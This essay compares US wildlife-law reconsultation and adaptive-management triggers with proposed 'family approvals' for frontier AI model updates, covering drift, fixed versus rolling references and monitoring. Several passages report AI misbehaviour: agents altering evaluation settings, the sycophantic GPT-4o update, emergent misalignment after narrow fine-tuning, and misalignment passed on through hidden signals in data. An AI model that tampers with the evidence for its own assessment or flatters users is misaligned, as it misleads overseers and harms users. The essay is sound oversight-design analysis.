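Wildlife law has a useful procedure for preparing for new listings of protected species. When an agency planning a project asks the wildlife agency which protected species live nearby, the reply also includes candidate species, which have no legal protection yet. Once the government formally proposes to list a species, the agency must confer with the wildlife agency about any action likely to jeopardise it. They can conduct that conference to the standard of a formal consultation. If the listing becomes final, the wildlife agency can then adopt the result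 as its biological opinion, provided there is no significant new information or change to the action.

A family approval could include a similar watch list of suspected threats, with a short analysis of each. Secret coordination between agents could have been on such a list before July. When evidence confirmed the threat, the developer would have had an analysis to update, and reviewers would have known which parts of the safety case to check first.

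### The exception Congress made in 2018

After *Cottonwood*, Forest Service officials complained that reopening whole plans took resources away from work in the forests. Congress responded in March 2018 with a law under which the Forest Service generally need not reopen a forest plan when the government lists a species or designates critical habitat.

The exemption ends once the plan is at least 15 years old and five years have passed since the law's enactment or the listing or designation, whichever came later. If the government listed a species in 2019, a plan from 2015 would stay exempt until 2030, while a plan from 2000 would lose its exemption in 2024. Ward and colleagues conclude that the law seems to postpone reinitiation rather than abolish it. The delay could affect many old plans. By January 2022, 72 of the Forest Service's 130 plans were overdue for revision because they were more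 than 15 years old.

Congress did not change the other three conditions, and projects under a plan still need their own consultations. In 2019, the wildlife agencies extended the exemption to all the land-use plans of the Bureau of Land Management, another federal agency, with no time limit. In 2021, they proposed also exempting both kinds of plan from the new-information condition, but the Code of Federal Regulations did not contain that broader exemption in August 2026.

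Supporters argue that reopening the plan duplicates work. The Forest Service normally has to consult on a timber sale in lynx habitat before anyone cuts trees, and that consultation will cover the lynx whether or not the plan does. The Forest Service estimated that consulting again on its lynx amendments took nearly 500 staff days and cost $246,555.

That is about a year's work for two people, on amendments that covered 18 forests, so it does not seem ruinous. Ward and colleagues say its significance is unclear without figures for other Forest Service work. They also compared timber volumes from 2015 to 2021 and found no noticeable difference between forests under the Ninth Circuit's rule and forests elsewhere. The comparison was rough, and individual projects may still have been delayed, but it gives little support to claims of severe disruption.

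Opponents of the exemption argue that project reviews miss cumulative effects, such as the mud from many bridge repairs. A review of the plan could protect the forest connecting two lynx populations, which no review of a single timber sale can do.

For AI, the argument in favour works only where later reviews exist. A new checkpoint that must pass a step-down review can be checked for the new threat during that review. Updates that the original approval allowed outright and models already in use get no such review, so a newly recognised threat should reopen the approval for both straight away.

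A short postponement might be reasonable for the rest of the family, as long as every step-down review covers the new threat in the meantime. The deadline for revising the whole case should be a few months at most, because the objection about cumulative effects still applies. The postponement shouldn't cover new information about a threat already in the safety case, because developers would then have a reason to describe every awkward discovery as a new threat.

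### How much doubt should be enough

The wildlife rule sets a very low threshold for reopening: new information need only reveal effects that "may affect" a species in a way nobody had considered. The European Code sets a considerably higher one, requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined".

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a full reassessment costs *F*, and that ignoring an event which really does undermine the safety case costs *M*. If the probability that the event undermines the case is *p*, the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × *M*. Assuming the reassessment would find any problem, it is worth doing when:

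*p* × *M* > *F*, or *p* > *F*/*M*

If a reassessment takes 100 staff days and the harm from a missed problem is equivalent to 10,000 staff days, reassessment is worthwhile whenever the probability of such a problem exceeds 1%. For a catastrophic risk, the harm is far larger, so the threshold should be lower still. A reviewer who waits for an argument to be "materially undermined" will probably require a probability much higher than 1% before reassessing.

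But a low threshold produces many false alarms. If 100 events each had a 1% chance of mattering, about 99 would be false alarms, and the reassessments would take 10,000 staff days to prevent one loss of the same size. False alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may start to skim, and staff may avoid running an interesting new test if any odd result would reopen the approval.

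A high threshold makes it easier to explain findings away. After the cyber-range result, a developer could point to the missing defenders, the disabled safeguards or the setup error and conclude that the result was not material. Some of those points might be correct, but the developer would be using them to avoid the review that should examine them.

Wildlife law reduces the problem by limiting the work needed for a first check. If an agency thinks an action is not likely to harm a species, it can ask the wildlife agency to agree in writing. The wildlife agency must reply within 60 days, or 120 with an extension, and if it agrees, the consultation ends. A reopened consultation generally follows the same process as a new one, according to Ward and colleagues, and can reuse earlier analysis that is still sound. For an AI safety case, most events would need only a short check. If that check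 took two staff days, it would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.02% in the example above.

The threshold for starting a consultation is low, but the consultation must finally decide whether the action is "likely" to jeopardise a species. This is a stricter standard, which the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 to mean more likely than not.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the problem with applying a strict standard too early. Since 2019, the wildlife agencies had considered an effect only if it was "reasonably certain to occur", which they argued meant the same as "likely". The judge disagreed and struck down the definition, partly because it excluded evidence of likely but uncertain effects before anyone had weighed the danger to the species.

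Under a family approval, anything that may affect a claim in the safety case could trigger a short written check against the argument. The approval would reopen if the check found reasonable grounds to think that the claim no longer had adequate support. Deciding whether support is adequate still requires judgement, so for the most severe threats it would be safer to reopen whenever the check could not rule out a problem.

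### Where the comparison with wildlife law fails

Formal consultation is slow. The standard timetable allows 90 days for the consultation and another 45 for the biological opinion, and Ward and colleagues say the process may take a year or more in practice. A forest changes slowly enough for the opinion to remain useful, but an AI developer could release several updates in that time, so the opinion might describe a model that nobody uses any more.

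The evidence is also easier to trust in wildlife law because salmon can't alter the count, although surveyors may miscount them. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, changed evaluation settings. A family approval needs a condition that wildlife law lacks. It should be reopened if there is any sign that a model it covers has interfered with the evidence for it.

The Endangered Species Act also sets one standard for everyone to use in the final decision, whereas AI developers, regulators and the public have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. So two honest reviewers could accept the same new information about a model and still disagree about whether its safety case is still valid.

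Wildlife law also has much stronger enforcement. After giving 60 days' notice, anyone can sue a federal agency for breaking the Endangered Species Act. In *Marsh*, *Pacific Rivers*, *Forest Guardians* and *Cottonwood*, outside groups sued agencies that maintained they did not have to consult again. Those agencies resisted even though they had a legal duty to protect wildlife. A company under a voluntary family approval would also have a commercial reason to resist, and outsiders might have no right to challenge its decision.

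Even with good enforcement, the second, third and fourth conditions depend on somebody noticing something new. A small update may have no effect a reviewer would think worth considering, and the same could be true of each of the next fifty updates.

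## Many small updates that add up to a large change

Suppose a family approval lets each update score up to one point lower than the model before it on a 100-point safety test. The developer releases an update every month, and each one scores a full point lower than the last. Every update passes, but after a year the model scores twelve points lower than the one the reviewers assessed.

The approval in this example uses a rolling reference, which means the developer compares each update with the previous one. With a fixed reference, the developer compares every update with the fully assessed reference model. If the first update loses a full point, later ones can't lose any more, so the total loss stays within one point however many updates follow.

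China's medical device regulator judges software retrained on new data against a fixed reference, the last registered version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a statistically significant difference in performance from that version makes the update a major change, which needs a new submission. The manufacturer manages minor changes itself. As with Lee and colleagues' template, a small test can miss a real difference. But because the reference is fixed, a loss that builds up over several updates gets easier to detect.

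Comparing each update with its predecessor is still useful for finding which update caused a loss, but the result shouldn't determine whether the update passes.

### Passing by luck

Even with a fixed reference, a bad update can pass by luck. Suppose an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer tests 20 such updates, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

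1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A test that wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable updates will probably pass at least one of 20 such updates. An honest team might train 20 candidate checkpoints, test them all and release the one that passes. A reviewer who sees only that result would badly underestimate the chance that the test was wrong.

One solution is to set a total allowance for error and divide it among the tests. If each of the 20 tests has a 0.25% chance of passing an unacceptable update, the chance that at least one does is just under 5%. This requires larger tests. The test described earlier, which allows no failures, would require about 60,000 trials per update instead of 30,000.

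The allowance works only if the developer counts every test, including those that an update failed. The approval could list using up all 20 tests as a condition for reopening the safety case. A developer that releases updates quickly would then face a full reassessment sooner than one that releases them slowly.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Researchers who study drug trials call a similar problem "bio-creep". A company can sometimes win approval for a drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each company compares its drug only with the most recent one approved this way, the approved drugs can gradually get worse.

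Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether many small updates to medical software could add up to a large change in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The FDA had proposed an approach much like its later change control plans, but had not specified how to decide which updates to approve.

They simulated software that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They measured its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

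- Fixed: keep the first model and approve no updates.
- Blind: approve every update.
- Reset: compare each update with the last approved model, which is a rolling reference.
- Baseline: compare each update with the first model, which is a fixed reference.
- BAC, for "bad approval count": compare each update with every model approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios": do much the same, but allow more room for error after the manufacturer has proved that a model is better than earlier ones.

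One simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but each pair of consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A manufacturer could do something similar unintentionally, for instance by repeatedly making its software simpler or cheaper.

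In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, every proposed update was a large improvement. The table gives sensitivity as a percentage, averaged over 50 runs. The Fixed row shows roughly where each simulation started.

| Policy | Steady decline: final model | Rise and fall: final model | Large improvements: average over the whole run |
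|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Blind | Useless | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

When the models declined steadily, the rolling reference led to a loss of about seven points and the fixed reference to a loss of about one. But the fixed reference did much worse in the second simulation. Once the models had improved, even a declining model was usually better than the original, so Baseline approved about 42 updates on average and lost some of the earlier gains. Reset approved fewer than three. It did well here because the models declined on both measures at once, and an update had to be better on at least one.

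A fixed reference therefore protects the starting level but none of the improvements made since. Suppose the reference model's filter stops 90% of attacks and a later version stops 99%. An update that lowered this back to 90% would pass. That may be tolerable if the safety case only relied on 90%, but not if the developer has used the better filter to justify releasing a more capable model. For safeguards, it would be safer to compare each update with every version approved so far, as BAC does.

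### What the guarantees cost

BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of a set number of rounds. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 per 15 rounds, which means at most a 20% chance of making one or more bad approvals in that window. Each new proposal uses up part of this allowance. It has to pass tests against the approved models, from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure. Once a set of tests falls outside the window, its share of the allowance becomes available again.

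This renewal lets approvals continue, but it also lets errors accumulate. Over ten successive windows, the policy could make two bad approvals on average and remain within its guarantee. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control error indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest that human experts could carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. A family approval with an expiry date would work similarly, though two years is far too long for frontier AI.

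The stricter policies also turned down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC approved about three on average over 20 rounds, while Blind approved 18. Average sensitivity under BAC was about two points lower than under Reset and four points lower than under Blind. All the policies except Fixed ended with models of about 80% sensitivity, according to the study's table, so the cost was mostly delay. (The accompanying text instead describes a 4% gap between the final models under BABR and Reset.)

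This kind of delay seems reasonable when a bad approval could be catastrophic. It is less reasonable for safety fixes, so an approval could include a faster route for updates if the developer can show that they only strengthen a safeguard.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions that frontier AI would often break. Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients stayed much the same and that the manufacturer tested each update on newly collected data. In another simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time and the proposed updates were worse on average. BAC's final model then had a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model, so it would have been better not to update the software. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that can handle such changes, because the earlier error guarantees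 hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

People who attack AI models keep changing their methods, so the developer should test both the reference model and the update against current attacks, just as it should retest both when elicitation improves.

### The European test for "similarly safe" models

The European Code of Practice already contains a test that uses a reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can be a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if:

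- it has been through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted with a developer's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

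Appendix 2.2 sets out when a new model is "similarly safe or safer". The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". No known difference between the two models, such as a weaker safeguard, should be likely to increase the risk materially. The developer may disregard "minor increases" in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

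If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside testing for that risk, give outside evaluators free access to study the risk after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report.

Campos (2025) explains the purpose with an example in *The EU Code of Practice*. If Anthropic trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once, showed that Opus, the most capable, was safe, and applied similar safeguards to the other two, it would have little extra work to do on them. Drift isn't a problem here because the developer compares both smaller models directly with Opus.

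Successive updates could become a problem. Suppose model A has been through the full assessment and model B qualifies as similarly safe. Can the developer use B as the reference for model C?

Samwald and colleagues do not explicitly forbid using B, a similarly safe model, as a reference model. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before any model goes on the market, with no general exception for similarly safe models. The developer must also send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies B's status as similarly safe. On a literal reading, B could then meet the conditions for a reference model.

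But Appendix 2.2 also refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for similarly safe models, and B could skip outside testing on that basis. If the developer skipped it, B has arguably not completed the full assessment and can't serve as a reference until it does. This stricter reading seems better because the Code tells developers to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing serious risks, and a chain of references would work against that aim. If a developer treated a two-point rise in a capability score as minor, a chain of five updates could raise the score by ten points.

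The AI Office could settle the question. It reviews the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance on the Code's concepts between reviews, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A family approval should state from the start that only a model that has been through every part of the full assessment can be a reference.

### When the reference model loses its status

If a reference model turns out not to be safe enough to serve as one, the Code gives the developer six months to find another safe reference model or to complete all the work that the comparison had let the developer skip.

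For example, if new tests on 1 March show that model A's risks are unacceptable, the developer has until 1 September to deal with model B's status. The six-month rule does not itself require the developer to withdraw B or retest it straight away. But other parts of the Code may require the developer to act sooner, since the same tests could also undermine the justification for B.

Six months is a long time in frontier AI, and if the Code allows chains, the delays might add up. Model C could keep its status while the developer spent six months on B, and then for another six months if B lost its status as a reference.

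Replacing the reference model may not solve the problem either. If model A lost its status because its tests were too weak, a replacement that passed the same tests is no more reassuring. When the reference model in a family approval fails, the case for every model that depends on it should be reopened immediately.

### How much a small change can do

Unlike in the examples so far, a small change to an AI model can have a large effect, and the effects of several small changes may not add up in a regular way.

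In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update, which included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward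 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Results from its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead with the release. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

A fixed reference model would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not measuring what changed. The company has since said it will block releases based on expert judgement even when the numbers look good. A family approval could similarly require a step-down review of an update whenever experienced testers report a change they can't explain.

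The episode is also a reason to run the required tests on the finished combination. Ten adjustments can form more than a thousand combinations of two or more, too many for anyone to test. But the developer will release only one, and can test that one thoroughly.

### Experiments on narrow training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples, can have even larger effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, sometimes claiming, for example, that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

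Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, write that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies that found that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken safety. Filters for toxic content don't help because these examples contain none.

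The choice of training examples also affects safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. Training on those examples made the model less safe.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a misaligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, although a person checking them would have seen only numbers.

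These results don't mean that every small update is dangerous. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The effect tended to be worse in larger models, which is a concern for frontier developers. But models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

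*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) also reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier research had suggested that a little more training could reverse the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when the paper controlled for answer length.

The effect is real, but researchers can't yet reliably predict when it will occur, so an update can't be assumed safe just because it is a short training run on harmless data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends checking a model's alignment at several points during training as well as at the end. This is especially sensible for a family of updates because, if misalignment appears late in training, several short runs on similar data might together cause it even if none would alone.

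*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single safety score for a fine-tuned model doesn't separate problems the model already had from those the training caused. Its benchmark measures the change from the original model and compares each harmful kind of training with a matching harmless kind. A developer measuring drift could use this method to find which update in a series caused the harm, while still using an absolute limit to decide whether the model is safe enough.

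Very small margins may be impossible to enforce. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large differences in safety results. If repeating the same training run can move a score by three points, whether an update stays within a one-point limit depends mostly on chance. The developer should repeat the training and testing several times to measure how much the score varies, and the margin set in the approval should reflect that variation. If the resulting margin is too wide to be safe, the test is not good enough to support a family approval.

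### The salmon and the dams

In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), a case about dams, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered harm that occurs in modest steps. The court also refused to give credit for a general promise of future improvements.

Young salmon and steelhead have to pass a series of federal dams on the Snake and Columbia rivers to reach the sea, and many die on the way. In 2000, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that running the dams as planned would jeopardise eight protected species. In 2004, it reviewed plans for the next ten years and concluded that they would not jeopardise any of the thirteen species then under review. The agency had changed its method and did not point to any improvement in the condition of the fish.

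Under the new method, the agency imagined a "reference operation", in which the existing dams ran as it considered best for the fish. It decided that some operations for irrigation, flood control and power were unavoidable, and treated them as part of the background. It then compared the proposed operations with this reference. It would consider how badly off the fish already were only if the proposed operations were appreciably worse than the reference.

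The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach because it would let an agency gradually destroy a species as long as "each step on the path to destruction is sufficiently modest". The court said the agency had to add the effects of the proposed operations to the harm the fish were already suffering, and ask whether the total would put the species in jeopardy.

The court said that an agency jeopardises a species only if it causes some new harm. The agency may therefore still take actions that leave a struggling species better off, but if a species is already in jeopardy, the agency may not make its position worse.

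A fixed reference model limits how far later models can move, but it is not enough by itself. A one-point loss matters much more if the reference model was barely safe. The reviewer also has to look at the total risk, including the effect of changes outside the family. A small gain in hacking ability might be acceptable when few people can get past the safeguards, but not after somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak.

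A developer could make almost any update look safe by comparing it with a reference model whose safeguards were switched off. The approval should therefore name the exact model, safeguards and tools that the reviewers assessed.

The same problem can return when a full reassessment produces a new reference model. If reviewers accept each new reference because it is only slightly riskier than the last, the family will drift as it would with a rolling reference, but more slowly. Each new reference model should have to meet the original standard for acceptable risk, and any change to that standard should need its own public justification.

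## Monitoring after approval: the record of adaptive management

A fixed reference model is useful only while someone keeps comparing updates with it. After approval, the developer has to keep running tests, counting incidents and reading logs, and act on what it finds. Wildlife and fisheries agencies have promised to monitor and respond in this way for decades, under the name of adaptive management. Their record is mostly poor, although a few programmes did much better.

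### How often agencies kept the promise

Carl Walters, who helped develop adaptive management, wrote in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997) that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan it for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large-scale experiments, and he considered just two of those well designed. Managers often thought the experiments would cost too much to monitor or would endanger sensitive species.

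In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters put the number of attempts at adaptive management at more than 100. Most had failed in the sense that nobody ever carried out an experimental programme. He blamed a shortage of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of running a complicated new programme.

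Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature more systematically. They found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, but only 61 claimed to describe it in practice. Those 61 covered 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data.

These figures probably make the record look worse than it is for present purposes. Some of the other 41 projects may have collected data without publishing any. Walters also set a high standard, because he wanted managers to treat their policies as experiments, for example by fishing one reef heavily and leaving a similar one alone. A manager who counted the fish every year and cut the catch when numbers fell would not have met that standard, but a family approval mostly needs that simpler routine.

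### Reports that never arrived

Agencies often fail at the simpler routine too. Biological opinions often require the action agency to monitor the effects of its work and send reports to the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS). For *Endangered Species Act* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, randomly sampled 128 files from the 831 formal consultations that five western FWS field offices had completed between 2003 and 2006. At least one report was due in 64 of those files. The FWS could produce all the required reports for 24 of the 64, some for 16, and none for 24.

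Some action agencies had never sent their reports. In other cases, FWS biologists couldn't tell whether a report had arrived or even whether the project had gone ahead. The sample covers only five offices and is now old, so it doesn't show how the FWS performs today. But the reasons staff gave would apply to many regulators. Biologists kept track of their own files, and when one left, the successor often didn't know what was due. Legal deadlines applied to new consultations but not to old reports. The FWS also judged its offices by how many consultations they finished on time, so chasing a report didn't improve an office's figures. Some managers said it wasn't their job to police other agencies.

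In one case, a 1992 biological opinion required yearly reports on how cattle grazing was affecting an endangered plant. The FWS reminded the action agency in 1994, but the agency still did not report regularly, and the grazing continued. In 2007 the agency reported that it could find no plants in a population that had once numbered more than 1,400. GAO points out that earlier reports might have helped prevent the loss.

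Missing reports can also make work look more harmful than it is. One agency got approval to maintain an average of 65 miles of trail a year but maintained only 33 in the first year. Without a report, the FWS would probably have assumed harm from all 65. In another case, monitoring helped show that the FWS had required workers to relocate a species' burrows from a wider area than necessary, so the FWS relaxed the rule for later projects. AI developers would have a similar reason to want good monitoring, since it can justify a larger family of updates or a looser limit.

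The FWS was no better at adding up harm across projects. It had a formal system for tracking total take for only three of the 497 protected species in the western states. Lawsuits had prompted two of those systems, the ones for the northern spotted owl and the bull trout. A family approval with a total limit on incidents would need a similar running count across all the products it covers, and the developer would have to set up the count before the first release.

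### What judges thought of the plans

In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, Ruhl and Fischman (2010) found 120 federal court decisions that used the phrase "adaptive management", which came from a smaller number of disputes. Sixty-nine cases involved a challenge to adaptive management of the environment or natural resources, and courts ruled on whether it was legal in 31 decisions. The government lost more than half of those 31.

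That is a poor result, because American courts usually defer to agencies. It is less striking given another figure they cite: the Forest Service won only 57.6% of 729 lawsuits over its management decisions. Some of the losses also had nothing to do with adaptive management, and people are more likely to sue over bad plans than good ones. The pattern in the judges' reasons is more informative than the win-loss record.

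Ruhl and Fischman call what agencies usually practise "a/m-lite". An agency approves a project, promises to monitor it, and says it will respond somehow if problems appear. It usually states no hypothesis for the monitoring to test, and often has no fixed procedure for learning from the results. For example, the Forest Service loosened the rules on campfires in a high mountain wilderness despite evidence of several problems, reasoning that it could monitor and adjust. A court ruled in 2007 that the plan to monitor and adjust did not make up for the agency's failure to deal with those problems first.

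Six years after their first study, Fischman and Ruhl reported in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (2016) that courts had come to understand adaptive management well and had overturned some a/m-lite practices. In a 2018 memorandum on the case law, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) found that courts tended to uphold plans that specified how the agency would monitor and the thresholds at which it would consider particular actions.

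Surviving a lawsuit doesn't show that a plan works, though. A trial court upheld a plan for the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming that promised to use a "structured framework" of criteria to move away from feeding elk in winter, a practice local politicians strongly supported. The plan neither described the framework nor defined the criteria.

Courts have been stricter when an agency tried to drop monitoring it had promised. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 allowed logging across a large part of Washington and Oregon and required surveys for more than 400 species. In 2004, the government removed the survey requirements because the plan was producing less timber than expected. A court struck down the change. It accepted that the government could drop the surveys, but they had been part of the reason for approving the plan, so the government first had to analyse properly what would happen without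 them. An AI developer that wants to read fewer logs, or replace its human reviewers with an automated monitor, should likewise have to amend the safety case first.

### Triggers for the smelt and the salmon

Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, define a trigger as a type of commitment that an agency negotiates in advance. Their later article, *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), argues that triggers make agencies more accountable by setting in advance when a plan must be reviewed. A reopening condition is a trigger in this sense. Two plans for fish in the American West show how a detailed trigger can still be weak.

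The delta smelt is a small fish that lives only in the estuary of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California. Large pumps there send water to farms and cities further south, and can draw in the smelt and kill them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) concluded that the pumping would not jeopardise the species, partly because of a plan built around a "risk assessment matrix". If conditions met the criteria in the matrix, a working group of experts had to convene to consider changes to how the pumps and dams operated.

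In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), Judge Wanger, of the federal trial court in eastern California, rejected the plan. It required the experts to meet but did not require anyone to act afterwards. Ruhl and Fischman emphasise that the plan was much more detailed than most. But all the detail concerned the process, and the judge could not find reasonable certainty that the process would lead to action to protect the fish.

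The next year, the same judge considered a plan for salmon and related fish in the same water system. He upheld its adaptive management provisions, though he faulted the biological opinion on other grounds. This plan required the agencies to reopen the consultation if the river became warmer than 56 degrees Fahrenheit. It also placed definite, enforceable requirements on the dam operators.

Many AI policies could fail in the same way as the smelt plan. Suppose a safety case requires an internal safety committee to meet within a week to consider further measures if the biology assistant's rate of harmful answers doubles. The committee could meet on time, discuss the problem seriously and change nothing, and the developer would still have kept its promise.

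A binding response can also fail. In December 2007, Judge Wanger ordered limits on the pumping to protect the smelt while the FWS wrote a new biological opinion. The species kept declining, and in 2018 the main autumn survey caught none. Pumping was only one of the threats to the smelt, and very few were left when the court imposed the limits.

The plan for the Columbia River dams had a different weakness. After the Ninth Circuit rejected the "reference operation" in 2008, the government wrote a new biological opinion, and in 2009 it added an adaptive management plan with biological triggers. The main trigger compared a four-year running average of returning wild adults with the low end of past returns. If the average fell too far, the agencies had to take rapid measures and then consider longer-term ones, including a study of whether to breach dams on the lower Snake River. The plan also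 set an earlier warning level.

Averaging makes sense for salmon, because returns vary a lot with ocean conditions and a single bad year may mean little. But it is slow to reveal a lasting drop. Suppose that 10,000 fish normally return each year, the trigger is an average of 5,000, and returns drop to 4,000 a year. The four-year average is 8,500 after the first bad year, 7,000 after the second and 5,500 after the third. It falls below the trigger only after the fourth, when it reaches 4,000.

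Where to set the trigger is also a political question. In *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning* (2012), Schultz and Nie call where to set them the most difficult question about triggers. Some groups want more cautious triggers because many species are already far below their earlier numbers. A trigger based on the worst years in a species' recent history lets conditions become nearly as bad as the worst on record before anyone has to respond.

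In 2011, a federal judge in Oregon rejected the biological opinion even with the new plan attached. The agencies had identified specific habitat projects only up to 2013, although the opinion ran until 2018 and relied on benefits from later projects. The triggers could not make up for the lack of specific projects after 2013. Ruhl and Fischman had already concluded from earlier cases that a procedure for adjusting a plan can't replace evidence that the plan will meet the legal standard.

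### Ducks and sandbars

The regulation of American duck hunting is probably the best-known success of adaptive management. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used the method to regulate mallard hunting since 1995. Learning for Sustainability's *Adaptive management* page describes the management of waterfowl harvests in North America as one of the method's most successful applications.

Biologists disagreed about whether hunters mostly shot ducks that would have died anyway or added to the number of deaths, and about how much breeding slows down when ducks are crowded. The FWS combined the competing views into four models and gave each the same weight. Every spring, air crews counted the mallards and the ponds they breed in. A table worked out beforehand then showed which hunting rules to use that autumn for each combination of mallard and pond counts. The options were a liberal, moderate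 or restrictive season, or no season.

The next spring's count tested the models. To see how, suppose there are only two models, A and B, each with a weight of 0.5. Model A gave the number of ducks that the crews actually counted a probability of 0.3, and model B gave it 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the new weight for model A is:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

Model B's weight falls to 0.25, and the FWS recalculates the table with the new weights. The better model gains influence without either side having to concede. A reviewer could use the same calculation to weigh the predictions that an AI developer records before testing each checkpoint.

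The scheme has faced less difficulty than this description suggests. From 1997, it produced the liberal season every year for more than two decades, so hunters rarely had reason to dispute the table, and the FWS learned little about what happens under stricter rules. Still, everyone knew in advance which count would lead to which season.

The Glen Canyon Dam experiments produced more surprising results. The dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, traps most of the sand that used to flow into the Grand Canyon, so the sandbars downstream have been wearing away. In 1996, the government released a week-long flood from the dam, hoping the water would lift sand from the riverbed and rebuild the bars. The bars grew at first, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and many of the gains soon washed away.

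Because of that result, managers waited in 2004 until natural floods on a tributary had brought in new sand before releasing the water, and the release built larger sandbars in the stretch where that sand had collected. A third flood followed in 2008, and in 2012 the Department of the Interior adopted a standing procedure for releasing floods when enough sand had arrived.

But that procedure came sixteen years after the first flood, and it left officials with discretion. In 2021, plenty of sand arrived, but officials did not release a flood because the reservoir behind the dam was so low. Scholars of the programme have also criticised it, including in a 2010 study with "A Cautionary Tale" in its title. Glen Canyon is better evidence that managers can learn from an experiment than that they will act on the results quickly.

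### What the better programmes had

The duck programme differs from the smelt plan mainly in what happened after the measurement. The FWS used the duck table to look up which hunting season to set, whereas the smelt matrix led to a meeting. Hawaii's turtle caps work like the duck table, since reaching a cap closes the fishery. The developer should therefore write down what it will do at each level of each measurement in a family approval before it has any results.

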